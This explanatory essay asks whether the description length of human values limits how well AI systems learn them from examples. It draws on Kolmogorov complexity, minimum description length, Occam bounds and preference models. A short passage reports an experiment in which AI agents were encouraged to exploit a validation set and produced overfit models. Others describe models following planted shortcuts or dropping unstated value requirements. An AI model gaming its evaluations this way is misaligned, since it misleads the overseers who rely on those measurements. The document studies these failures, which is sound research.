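# Does the description length of human values limit how well they can be learned?

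## The claim that human values are complex, and how description length is measured

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act as people would want. A long-standing claim in the field is that human values have high algorithmic complexity, meaning that no short computer program can specify what people care about. The claim began as a warning to anyone who hoped to write a good goal directly into a machine. Most developers now collect human judgements instead, such as which of two answers a person prefers, and train a system to predict them. If the claim is true, does the length of the full description limit how well a system can learn human values from examples?

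The question matters because people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour ever shows. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had occasion to run away from one, so his past behaviour doesn't reveal that preference. A music service can fill such gaps with statistics about other listeners, and a mistake only means that someone hears a song they dislike. A system with more power over the world has to predict more of what people value, including their attitudes to events that have never happened.

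### The complexity-of-value thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the claim in *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. According to the thesis, an AI that had to do the right thing without looking at humans again once built would need goals containing a large amount of information, and an AI whose goals fit in a few lines of code would not act acceptably. This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis alone allows that a good goal could be about as easy to write down as the paperclip goal.

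The thesis covers only goals that are specified directly. Yudkowsky summarizes it as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". In the comments below the entry, he explains that a solution is "meta" if the AI works out what people would want on fuller reflection, spots ambiguities in labelled data and asks about them, or models what its user means. An earlier summary, in the revision history on the discussion forum LessWrong, mentions a rule that learns complicated classifications from labelled instances as an alternative to a simple hard-coded goal. The thesis therefore does not rule out learning, because a learning algorithm can be short even when what it learns is long.

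The thesis is true if no workable and morally acceptable development method offers a reliably knowable way to give an AI direct preferences of low algorithmic complexity and still achieve enough of the possible value. Yudkowsky illustrates the restriction on methods with a tiny abstract computer that finds human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. Such a program might be very short, but it would not refute the thesis, because it would need an infeasible amount of computation and would mistreat the minds inside it.

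One commenter doubted that degrees of complexity make any practical difference. The commenter argued that nobody is ready to commit forever to one concrete specification, and that this would be true even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible. A reply in the same thread argued that if even a small request is hard to specify, such as having an AI paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars, then the difficulty also affects people who have no plans for humanity's long-term future.

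Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with a list from the moral philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, fair distribution, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. People often explain one item by another and say, for example, that freedom matters because free people are happier. Yudkowsky tests such explanations by imagining a powerful system that pursues only happiness. A weak system might grant people some freedom because this makes them a little happier, but a powerful one would find something more effective, such as keeping a huge number of brains at maximum happiness, and would then have no reason to provide freedom. If people would object to that outcome, they did not value freedom only as a means to happiness.

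The entry derives the thesis from three narrower propositions, together with orthogonality. Intrinsic complexity is the proposition that value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an example he calls very bad but useful, in which a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several labelled datasets, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person in a simulated world. The programmer then says that beliefs should be true and relationships real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's explanations adds something that the earlier ones did not imply.

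Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce all this to one elegant principle fail. Yudkowsky's examples of such attempts include Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that people value better compression of what they sense. Yudkowsky admits that no single argument defeats every such proposal, and he relies on the counting argument that few strings have short descriptions.

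Fragility of value concerns how much value is lost when a specification contains errors. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes and an AI has only 950 of them, the result might be none of the value instead of 95% of it, for instance because the missing bytes specified that somebody conscious has to live the happy life. Fragility does not follow from length, because a long specification could tolerate many small mistakes and a short one could fail completely on a single wrong symbol.

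Yudkowsky also argues that skill at finding out facts has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. He thinks this is why humans, whom evolution selected for answering questions about fruit trees and snakes, could go on to discover general relativity. If value has no such core, an AI that behaves well on moral problems A, B and C may still fail on an unfamiliar problem D. Labelled data may not give all 1,000 bytes "a chance to cast an unambiguous causal shadow into the data", and he thinks it would be very bad if 50 bytes stayed ambiguous. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so 2^400 different specifications would agree with every label. The data must also cover the right cases, however many labels there are. If every person in the examples is conscious, even a million labels can't settle whether the happy person must be conscious.

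### The shortest program

The 1,000 bytes are an illustration, and to put a real figure in their place one needs a way to measure descriptions. Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a code that sender and receiver fix in advance. The most general choice of code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, also called its algorithmic complexity, is then the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

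$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is the machine that runs the programs and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Three sequences of 10,000 bits each illustrate the definition for Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. One repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line loop prints it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the sequence itself. In the remaining sequence 0s are about four times as common as 1s. It looks irregular, yet the imbalance alone allows a code of roughly 7,200 bits.

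The definition extends from strings of digits to functions, so it can be applied to values. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. For human values, the function would take a description of an outcome and return a verdict or a score.

The choice of language changes an object's description length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. For example, someone can write a LISP program that translates any Java program into LISP, so the shortest LISP description of an object is never longer than the shortest Java description plus a fixed allowance for the translator. The same argument works in the other direction. Hernández-Orallo (2026) points out in *Artificiality's First Exam* that the constant can be as large as an interpreter for the other language,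 and Grünwald warns that the result is not very informative for small samples. If the object is around 1,000 bytes, the interpreter could easily be longer than the object itself. A figure in bits for human values therefore has no clear meaning unless the language is specified.

Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, because no program can take an arbitrary string and return the length of its shortest description. Any program that outputs the string gives an upper limit on that length, and a shorter program would lower the limit. But Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that large Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to verify. Similarly, a short specification of human values that demonstrably worked would refute the complexity-of-value thesis, but failed attempts to find one can only support the thesis, not prove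 it.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for how long the program takes to run, so the machine that re-runs evolution would count as a short description of human values. One standard remedy is to allow only programs that finish within a time limit. Yudkowsky writes of complexity "in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense", but because he requires workable methods, his thesis is closer to this time-limited version than to the plain definition.

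Most everyday descriptions rely on what the listener already knows. Conditional complexity, written $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when the machine is also given $y$. The difference $K(x) - K(x \mid y)$ is the number of bits that $y$ saves. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) uses this saving to measure how much a hint helps a language model. For a model that answers without a separate thinking stage, the description length of a text is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model produces it, so a hint that saves $b$ bits makes the text $2^b$ times as likely. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of "the kings and queens of England", a short phrase that can replace a long list of names because the model has memorised the list. A machine that hasn't memorised it would need a description containing the names.

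### A rule and its exceptions

Real judgements are noisy, and people who want to learn from them seldom want a program that reproduces every slip. Jorma Rissanen proposed a practical alternative in 1978, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarise it as the view that the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of them. In its oldest form, the two-part code, one chooses the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

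$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data $D$ with the help of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fits well, the second part only has to list its errors.

Suppose a person has given 100 yes-or-no verdicts on whether it was acceptable to break a particular promise. A sender wants to transmit the verdicts to a receiver who already has descriptions of the 100 cases. This is the usual arrangement, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it with a sender called Alice and a receiver called Bob. Alice could send the verdicts one by one, at one bit each. She could also send a rule, such as that breaking a promise is acceptable when it prevents serious harm, and then list the exceptions. Suppose the rule takes 40 bits in the agreed code and gets five verdicts wrong. Alice needs 7 bits to state the number of exceptions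 and 27 bits to identify the right set of five from about 75 million possible sets. The total is 74 bits, which is shorter than the 100 bits needed without the rule. An extra clause about promises made under pressure might take 25 more bits and leave only one exception. The total would then be 79 bits, so adding the clause would make the message longer.

With 1,000 verdicts and the same error rates the order reverses:

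| What Alice sends | Bits for the rule | Total for 100 verdicts | Total for 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict, no rule | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Short rule, wrong in 5% of cases | 40 | 74 | 333 |
| Longer rule, wrong in 1% of cases | 65 | 79 | 153 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A longer rule shortens the total description only when it saves enough bits across the cases to offset its extra length, so a learner that follows the MDL principle on a small sample will choose a cruder rule than the one the person uses.

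The weak point of this method is measuring the length of the rule. Grünwald observes that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another, so a careless choice of code makes the procedure arbitrary. If the rule is a neural network, Alice would also have to decide how precisely to state a vast number of parameters. A prequential code avoids this because she never has to send the model. She sends the labels in batches and encodes each batch with a model trained on the earlier ones, and Bob can repeat the training at every step.

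In current practice the rule is usually a preference model, which is a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people prefer. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer takes a language model and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in its 2025 edition of the method, converts it so that it returns a single score $r$ for each answer. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

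$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If one answer scores two points higher than another, the model predicts with a probability of about 88% that a person will choose it. A human choice that agrees with this prediction takes about 0.18 bits to encode, and one that disagrees takes about 3.1 bits. Training raises the probability of the choices that people made, which is the same as shortening the second part of the two-part code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, emphasises that only differences between scores affect the formula. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another without showing that either is good. When a developer uses the scores to train another system, the preference model is called a reward model.

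### Three lengths behind one word

People who call human values complex may have any of three lengths in mind. The first is the length of an exact description from scratch, $K(f)$, where $f$ is the function that returns the verdicts. The second is the length of an exact description given knowledge of the world, $K(f \mid \theta)$, where $\theta$ is a trained model or some other store of knowledge. The third is the length needed to reach a stated accuracy. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, call this task complexity and define it as the length of the shortest program whose average score on a task reaches some target $\delta$. They introduced the measure because machine learning produces approximate answers, and 90% or even 99% accuracy may take far less information than 100%. In the conditional form of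 their measure, the program may consult a trained model, and for some tasks they found such programs that were only kilobytes long.

Background knowledge and tolerance for error can shorten a description but never lengthen it by more than a small constant, because a program can ignore a model it is given, and an exact program also meets any lower standard. How much they shorten it is an empirical question, and the example of worthwhile happiness shows how large the reduction could be.

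A description of human values from scratch would have to start from something like the positions of particles and evaluate the life they make up. It would have to define a brain, a true belief, and the difference between a friendship and a hallucinated one. Yudkowsky compares this to writing by hand a formal rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. Most of the description would define minds, beliefs and friendships, which aren't specific to values and which a system would have to represent anyway to predict what people do.

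If the machine already has that knowledge, the description might shrink to a sentence such as "happiness in a life with true beliefs and real relationships." The sentence works only to the extent that the machine's concepts match those of the people who wrote it, and correcting any mismatch takes more bits. Knowledge of the world also makes it unnecessary to list values that follow from other values. For example, a person who wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine helps will usually want the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx builds on such links to argue, against a widespread assumption in AI safety, that human values are not irreducibly complex. His argument shortens the list of things that people want as means to something else. Frankena's list contains things that people want for their own sake, and the vaccine example doesn't show how long that list must be.

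Under a looser standard, a program could be asked to read ordinary diary entries and agree with human raters 95% of the time about whether the writer's happiness is worthwhile. It might manage this by outputting "yes" whenever the writer sounds content and mentions neither drugs nor deception. Such a program would contain nothing about wires in brains or simulated worlds, since diaries hardly ever mention them. But its score is an average over ordinary diary entries, and it could do very badly on a set of cases where brain wires and simulated worlds were common.

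Yudkowsky's worry about labelled data depends on this last gap. His 1,000 bytes are an exact specification, but he names neither a language nor any background knowledge. The figure looks far too small for a description from scratch, given what he says about cats. It makes more sense as the extra information needed by a machine that already has human concepts. On either reading, a model can learn enough from ordinary examples to score highly while 50 of the bytes remain undetermined, because the examples don't include the cases that would determine them.

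## How many examples a description of a given length requires

Suppose Yudkowsky's figure of 1,000 bytes is right, so that a machine needs 8,000 more bits to specify worthwhile happiness exactly, and it has to get them from labelled examples. Learning theory can convert this length into a number of examples. The main result is the Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Its proof needs only counting and one fact about averages.

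### From length to a guarantee

Suppose a person judges $n$ cases drawn independently from one large pool, and a learner looks for a rule that reproduces the verdicts. A rule's training error is the share of the $n$ cases in which it disagrees with the person. Its true error is the same share across the whole pool. The true error determines how well the rule works on new cases, but the learner can measure only the training error.

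Take a single rule that the learner picked before seeing any verdicts. Its training error behaves like an opinion poll with $n$ respondents, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading such a poll can be. The probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 cases, for example, the chance of a gap above five percentage points is below 0.7%.

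In practice a learner picks its rule after seeing the verdicts, and if it can choose among enough rules, one of them will fit by luck. The proof therefore has to cover every rule that the learner might pick. At most $2^L$ rules have descriptions of $L$ bits or fewer, provided that no complete description is also the beginning of a longer one (telephone numbers have the same property). The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact that mathematicians call the union bound. So the chance that even one of these rules has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most $2^L e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $d$, the acceptable risk of failure, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the guarantee. With probability at least $1-d$, every rule of at most $L$ bits satisfies

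$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}.$$

The guarantee is stronger when some rule fits all the verdicts. A rule with true error $p$ agrees with $n$ independent verdicts with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. Adding this up over the $2^L$ rules shows that, again with probability at least $1-d$, any rule that fits perfectly has

$$\text{true error} \le \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{n}.$$

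Halving the error now takes twice as many examples, whereas halving the gap in the general case takes four times as many.

For the 1,000-byte specification, $L$ is 8,000, and with $d = 0.05$ the numerator is about 5,548. If a rule fits perfectly, about 111,000 examples guarantee a true error of at most 5%. If no rule fits perfectly, guaranteeing a gap of at most five percentage points takes about 1.1 million examples.

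| Length of the rule | Examples for 5% error, perfect fit | Examples for a 5-point gap, imperfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bytes | 5,600 | 56,000 |
| 1,000 bytes | 111,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 megabyte | 111 million | 1.1 billion |

Each extra bit of description length adds about 14 examples when a rule fits perfectly and about 139 when none does. Lowering the risk of failure from one in 20 to one in a million adds only about 216 examples to the 111,000.

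The number of candidate rules can be very large because only its logarithm enters the formula. Goldblum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a developer who tests 100 million models on the same 20,000 validation cases and picks the best. They calculate with 99% confidence that the chosen model's validation error is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The formula above gives a tighter bound of 2.4 points.

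The learner doesn't have to know in advance how long the person's rule is. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the guarantee in which each rule's margin of error depends on its own length. It allows a rule of $\ell$ bits a failure probability of $d/2^{\ell}$, and these probabilities add up to no more than $d$. The guarantee then depends on the length of the rule the learner returns. A learner that always returns the shortest rule that fits will never return one longer than the person's own.

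The proof works for any code that is fixed before anyone sees the verdicts. The code can therefore include a language model trained beforehand, and $L$ is then the conditional length $K(f \mid \theta)$ instead of the length from scratch. If a description from scratch took a megabyte and a trained model cut it to 1,000 bytes, the guarantee would require 111,000 examples instead of 111 million. Accepting some error lowers the number again. If a learner considered only 50-byte rules and found one that was wrong on 2% of 56,000 training examples, the rule's true error would be at most 7%, even if the exact specification were 20 times longer.

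### How many bits a comparison carries

A learner might manage with fewer examples than the Occam bound requires, but exact identification still takes a minimum number. If $2^{8000}$ specifications are equally likely and each comparison has two possible outcomes, then $n$ comparisons can produce at most $2^n$ different records of answers. The learner can name only one specification for each record, so it needs at least 8,000 comparisons to be sure of naming the right one. With 7,990, its chance of success is at most one in 1,024. Choosing the comparisons cleverly can't lower this minimum, because there are at most $2^n$ records however they are chosen.

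People also make mistakes and change their minds. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, each label carries less information. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of uncertainty, and the random errors account for

$$\tfrac14 \log_2 4 + \tfrac34 \log_2 \tfrac43 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

of it. That leaves about 0.19 bits per comparison, so near-certain identification takes at least 42,000 comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an error rate of one quarter corresponds to two answers whose scores differ by about 1.1 points. A difference of two points means fewer errors, and a comparison can then carry up to 0.47 bits.

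Even without noise, most comparisons provide less than one bit of information, because a label provides a full bit only if the learner considered both answers equally likely. When a learner can predict labels with 95% confidence, each new label provides at most 0.29 bits on average, and at 99% confidence at most 0.08. Learning from randomly chosen cases therefore becomes less efficient as the learner improves.

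An invented example shows how the minimum relates to the Occam bound. In an extreme version of Yudkowsky's intrinsic complexity, value would be a list of 8,000 independent yes-or-no facts. In this example, each case depends on one fact, and all the facts come up equally often. A learner that remembers every fact it has seen and guesses the rest reaches an average error of 5% after about 18,400 examples, by which point it has seen about 90% of the facts. It needs about 76,500 examples on average to see them all. The Occam bound of 111,000 is not far above these figures, so if values had no shared pattern, their description length would roughly determine how many examples are needed.

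A learner needs many more examples if some facts come up rarely. Suppose the last 400 of the 8,000 facts, which correspond to Yudkowsky's 50 missing bytes, together decide only one case in 10,000. A learner that knows none of them is still right in more than 99.99% of cases. To meet each of them at least once, it would need about 26 million examples on average. The specification is still 8,000 bits long, and the learner needs the extra examples only because these 400 facts so rarely decide a case in the pool.

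### Long rules that are easy to learn, and short ones that are hard

The Occam bound guarantees that learning will succeed with enough examples, so a long description does not prove that learning will fail. For example, a person might accept a medical treatment whenever its risk is below an exact threshold that takes a million digits to write out. A learner can place its own threshold between the highest risk the person accepted and the lowest the person refused. Its error exceeds 5% only if no example fell among the 5% of cases just below the true threshold, or none fell among the 5% just above it. With $n$ examples, each of these has a probability of at most $e^{-0.05n}$, so 74 examples are enough for 95% confidence. A description that is 95% accurate can be very short because the later digits of the threshold hardly affect any verdict.

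A short rule can also be infeasible to learn. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key, and without the key nobody can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses using a feasible amount of computing. Modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. If the key has 128 bits and the learner already knows the rest of the program, the Occam bound requires only about 1,800 examples. With 95% confidence, any key that reproduces them all will be right in at least 95% of new cases. The examples contain enough information, but the learner has no practical way to find the key among $2^{128}$ candidates.

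Human verdicts are presumably not encrypted, but ordinary training can present a milder form of the same difficulty. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) studied parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They designed a training objective that adds the description length of a network's weights to that of the labels given the network. They compared networks that started from random weights with one whose weights they had set by hand, using a compiler that translates a program into a transformer, the standard type of network in language models.

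All the networks classified the training strings perfectly. The network with weights set by hand took about 870 bits to describe and correctly classified every test string whose length was outside the training range. Training on the same objective from random weights produced a network of about 2.8 million bits that was right on only 60% of those strings, barely better than the 56% from ordinary training. The short solution scored far better on the objective, but the standard training procedure never found it. In a smaller network, part of the problem came from the code for the weights. Training had turned it into a single broad cluster of likely values, but a short solution needs several narrow ones.

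Researchers chose parity because it is hard for transformers. Still, the experiment separates whether a short rule exists from whether a learner finds it. The Occam bound applies to a learner that finds a short rule whenever one fits the data. A real network may settle on a much longer rule, and then only the weaker guarantee for that longer rule applies.

### Which rules networks prefer

How well networks learn therefore depends on their inductive bias, meaning whatever makes them learn one rule rather than another when both fit the data. Some bias is unavoidable. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner has the same accuracy on unseen examples when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions. This is because the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others when every labelling is equally likely. People often cite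 such results, known as no-free-lunch theorems, to argue that each kind of problem needs a specially designed learner.

Goldblum and colleagues restate the result in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. For $n$ random labels from $C$ classes, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $p$ has an average loss (its cross-entropy, which measures in natural units how many bits the labels take given the classifier's predictions) of at least

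$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\left(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log(1/\delta) + c\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the programming language. The term $\ln C$ is the loss from pure guessing. A classifier can beat guessing on random labels only by storing some of them, and each bit in its description saves at most about one bit of labels. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier of 8,000 bits could save about 0.008 bits per label, leaving aside the constant. If human verdicts were like this, no amount of data would help.

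Goldblum and colleagues showed that the labels in real datasets, unlike random labels, can often be compressed. They trained networks on tabular and image data, compressed the networks, and added up the bits needed for the network, the code and the remaining errors. For most of the datasets, the total was well below the length of the raw list of labels. The same test would work for human judgements. If a model shortens the description of a large enough set of judgements, even with its own length included, the judgements must contain a pattern.

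The researchers also tested which patterns networks favour, using models that are now old. One experiment used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They generated number sequences from small formulas built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position $i$ in the sequence. For example, the formula $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smallest did.

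This preference could have come from the training text, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2 networks whose weights were still random. These networks also produced repetitive strings of 0s and 1s far more often than chance would. In another experiment, the researchers arranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays and advertisement clicks, into small pictures and trained a network designed for photographs on them. The network learned the data well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. An Occam bound computed from the network's compressed size accounted for most of its accuracy.

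These experiments undermine the argument that a machine needs a purpose-built theory of human values before it can learn any, but they don't show that a network's bias favours the right account of those values. Goldblum and colleagues measured simplicity in languages made for short number sequences, and a network's preferences can differ from program length. For example, a few lines of code compute parity, but the networks that Shaw and colleagues trained ended up with something thousands of times longer. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers can't carry out many simple algorithms because they do a limited amount of computation per input.

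### Measuring the length of what a network has learned

Applying the Occam bound to a real network requires knowing how many bits it takes to describe the network's rule. Storing a billion parameters takes billions of bits, which would make the bound useless with any realistic amount of data. Researchers have recently tried two ways to describe the same network in fewer bits.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had an AI agent improve models on eight tasks by repeatedly checking them against a validation set. Another agent summarised the successful method in a prompt of at most 32 tokens, or word pieces. A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from this prompt and the training data, without access to the validation set. At 38 of the 41 points where the original agent had improved its model, the rebuilt model was at most 5% worse. The researchers also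 gave agents full access to the validation set and encouraged them to exploit it. Those agents produced 38 models that did much better on validation cases than on new ones, and a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce the advantage for any of them.

One of the eight tasks was to train a reward model on 160,000 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The agent that rebuilt the model from a 32-token prompt still had all the comparisons, and the prompt only told it how to train on them, so the result doesn't show that 32 tokens can describe human preferences. It supports the claim that developers can try many training recipes without much danger of fitting the validation set by luck. The formal guarantee is loose, however. With 5,000 validation cases and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token prompt allows a gap of about 20 percentage points between the validation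 error rate and the true one, and it doesn't apply to the logarithmic loss used to measure the reward model.

The prequential code measures what the network itself has learned. Suppose Alice uses it to send Bob 1,000 verdicts in three batches, retraining her model after each. The first 100 verdicts take one bit each because she has no model yet. The next 300 take 0.6 bits each and the last 600 take 0.4, for a total of 520 bits. A model trained on all 1,000 verdicts could encode them at 0.3 bits each, or 300 bits. The difference of 220 bits, called the prequential regret, is the number of extra bits Alice used because she sent verdicts before her model had learned the pattern. It estimates the model's length, since Bob can rebuild the final model from what he receives.

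*Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, by Lincen Yang and colleagues, makes this estimate precise. It encodes the trained parameters using the distribution of parameters that the same training procedure would produce on other labels. The expected prequential regret is at least as large as the parameters' description length in that code if one condition holds. The trained model must give the actual labels at least as high a probability as would an observer who knew only the inputs and the final parameters. This condition fails if the model fits poorly, or if the parameters memorise the labels so thoroughly that the observer could infer them. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network.

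The researchers then trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 99 on the 100-class version, CIFAR-100. They split the training data into 40 growing batches and compared each network's prequential regret with its generalisation gap, the difference between its performance on training and test images. The correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.92. An earlier measure of the information in the parameters had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate. Correlations on CIFAR-100 were also above 0.9. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative prequential regret, although a length cannot be negative, and all three had failed to learn even the training images.

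The evidence covers one family of image networks, and every network in a comparison learned the same task. It shows that networks with a lower prequential regret generalise better, but it is little help in judging whether a task with a longer rule needs proportionally more data, which is what matters for human values. The formal guarantee doesn't answer that question either. For deterministic training, its formula also includes a term for recording which cases were in the training set, and this term alone is so large that the guarantee would hold even if the network got every test label wrong. The case for the measure therefore rests on the correlations, which nobody has yet tested on language models or preference data.

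### When new cases come from somewhere else

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same pool as the training cases. When they don't, the error can grow at most a hundredfold if no kind of case is more than 100 times as common in use as it was in training. To guarantee an error of at most 5% in use, the learner would then need an error of 0.05% on the training pool, which takes about 11 million examples for the 1,000-byte specification. If some kind of case never appears in the pool, no number of examples gives any guarantee about it.

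A preference for short rules can then make the problem worse. Chenxiao Yang and colleagues describe a learner that must recognise strings made of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data contain all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 are correct. Listing these two can take fewer bits than stating the general rule, so a learner that minimises description length may choose the list and reject every longer string. Similarly, if everyone in the training cases is conscious, such a learner will drop the requirement that the happy person be conscious, because the rule is shorter without it.

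Their experiments show how complete such a failure can be. They trained small transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. Some had access to everything written so far, and others only to the part of the problem being solved. The Occam guarantees for the two designs differ by little more than a constant factor. The researchers then planted a shortcut in the training data, such as an earlier number that always equaled the final answer. On new problems where the shortcut still held, the transformers with full access were right at least 99.7% of the time in all six versions of the experiment. When the shortcut no longer matched the answer, their accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and most of their answers followed the shortcut. The accuracy of transformers without access to the shortcut stayed at 86% or above.

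The researchers built these shortcuts deliberately, so the experiments can't show how often natural data contain them. But they do show that a model can be almost perfectly accurate on new cases from the training pool and still have learned an entirely different rule from the intended one. There is separate evidence on how preference models behave on unfamiliar cases.

### Counting objectives and people

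Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, took another approach and asked how much communication people and AI systems need before they agree. The framework has $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information about the state, and they exchange messages. They have reached agreement when, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. In the worst case, any method of reaching agreement takes at least on the order of

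$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise. From this result Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that developers should look for a small set of values on which people can agree.

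The formula supports this conclusion only for certain values of $M$. With two agents and a tolerance of 0.05, 8,000 objectives would take roughly 140,000 bits (about 17 kilobytes), up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is exponential, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective, since a world with 100 yes-or-no features has $2^{100}$ states. But the proof builds its hard case from $M$ separate worst-case tasks, so agreement on one doesn't help with the next. The dispute over the complexity of human values is about whether they have this structure, and the theorem doesn't resolve it because it takes the number of separate objectives as given.

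The number of agents matters more in the formula because it is squared, so a million people contribute a factor of a trillion. The square comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, including every pair of people. A developer who only wanted a system to predict each person's judgements, including their disagreements, would not need this agreement.

The agents in Nayebi's framework also apply the same scoring functions, and they disagree because they have different beliefs about the state of the world. A machine that learns values from examples may know the facts of a case but lack the function that scores them. The theorem therefore gives no minimum number of labelled examples.

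Nayebi's results on the number of states are closer to the problem of learning from examples. For one natural class of protocols, in which each bit of a message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor, the minimum amount of communication also grows in proportion to the number of states. Agents with limited computing power, who learn about one another's beliefs by drawing samples, can do much worse. Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents disagree only about a state whose probability shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, so they need exponentially many samples to detect the disagreement. Nayebi recommends that oversight concentrate on situations where safety is at stake, because no feasible amount of sampling covers every situation.

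## How long a description of human values might be

Yudkowsky offered 1,000 bytes only as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Published guesses range from the equivalent of a thousand lines of code to a terabyte. Much of the spread comes from people measuring different things. Some count only what humans inherit, some also count what humans learn, and some estimate how much a machine would need to know to look after people passably well.

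### Arguments for a long description

Frankena's list is the most direct evidence for complexity, since its items are hard to reduce to one another. But the list is short, at about 600 bytes of plain English text, and a weight for each of its 18 entries, accurate to one part in a thousand, would add only 180 bits. Most of the length of a full description must therefore come from specifying what the words mean. The list includes pleasures "of all or certain kinds" and a just distribution of goods, but it doesn't specify which kinds of pleasure or which distributions are just. The Arbital entry argues that many of these terms have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from worthless ones. Fixed weights would also fail if, for example, the importance of freedom depends on how safe people already are.

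Many people feel that goodness ought to be simple. According to *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels*, this may be because the brain computes how good something is and delivers the result as a single quantity, so people notice the result but not the computation. Someone who sees at once that a universe full of tiny programs registering pleasure would be a bad version of happiness may expect a machine to learn to make the same judgement from a few examples, even though a judgement that feels quick and easy can depend on a long computation.

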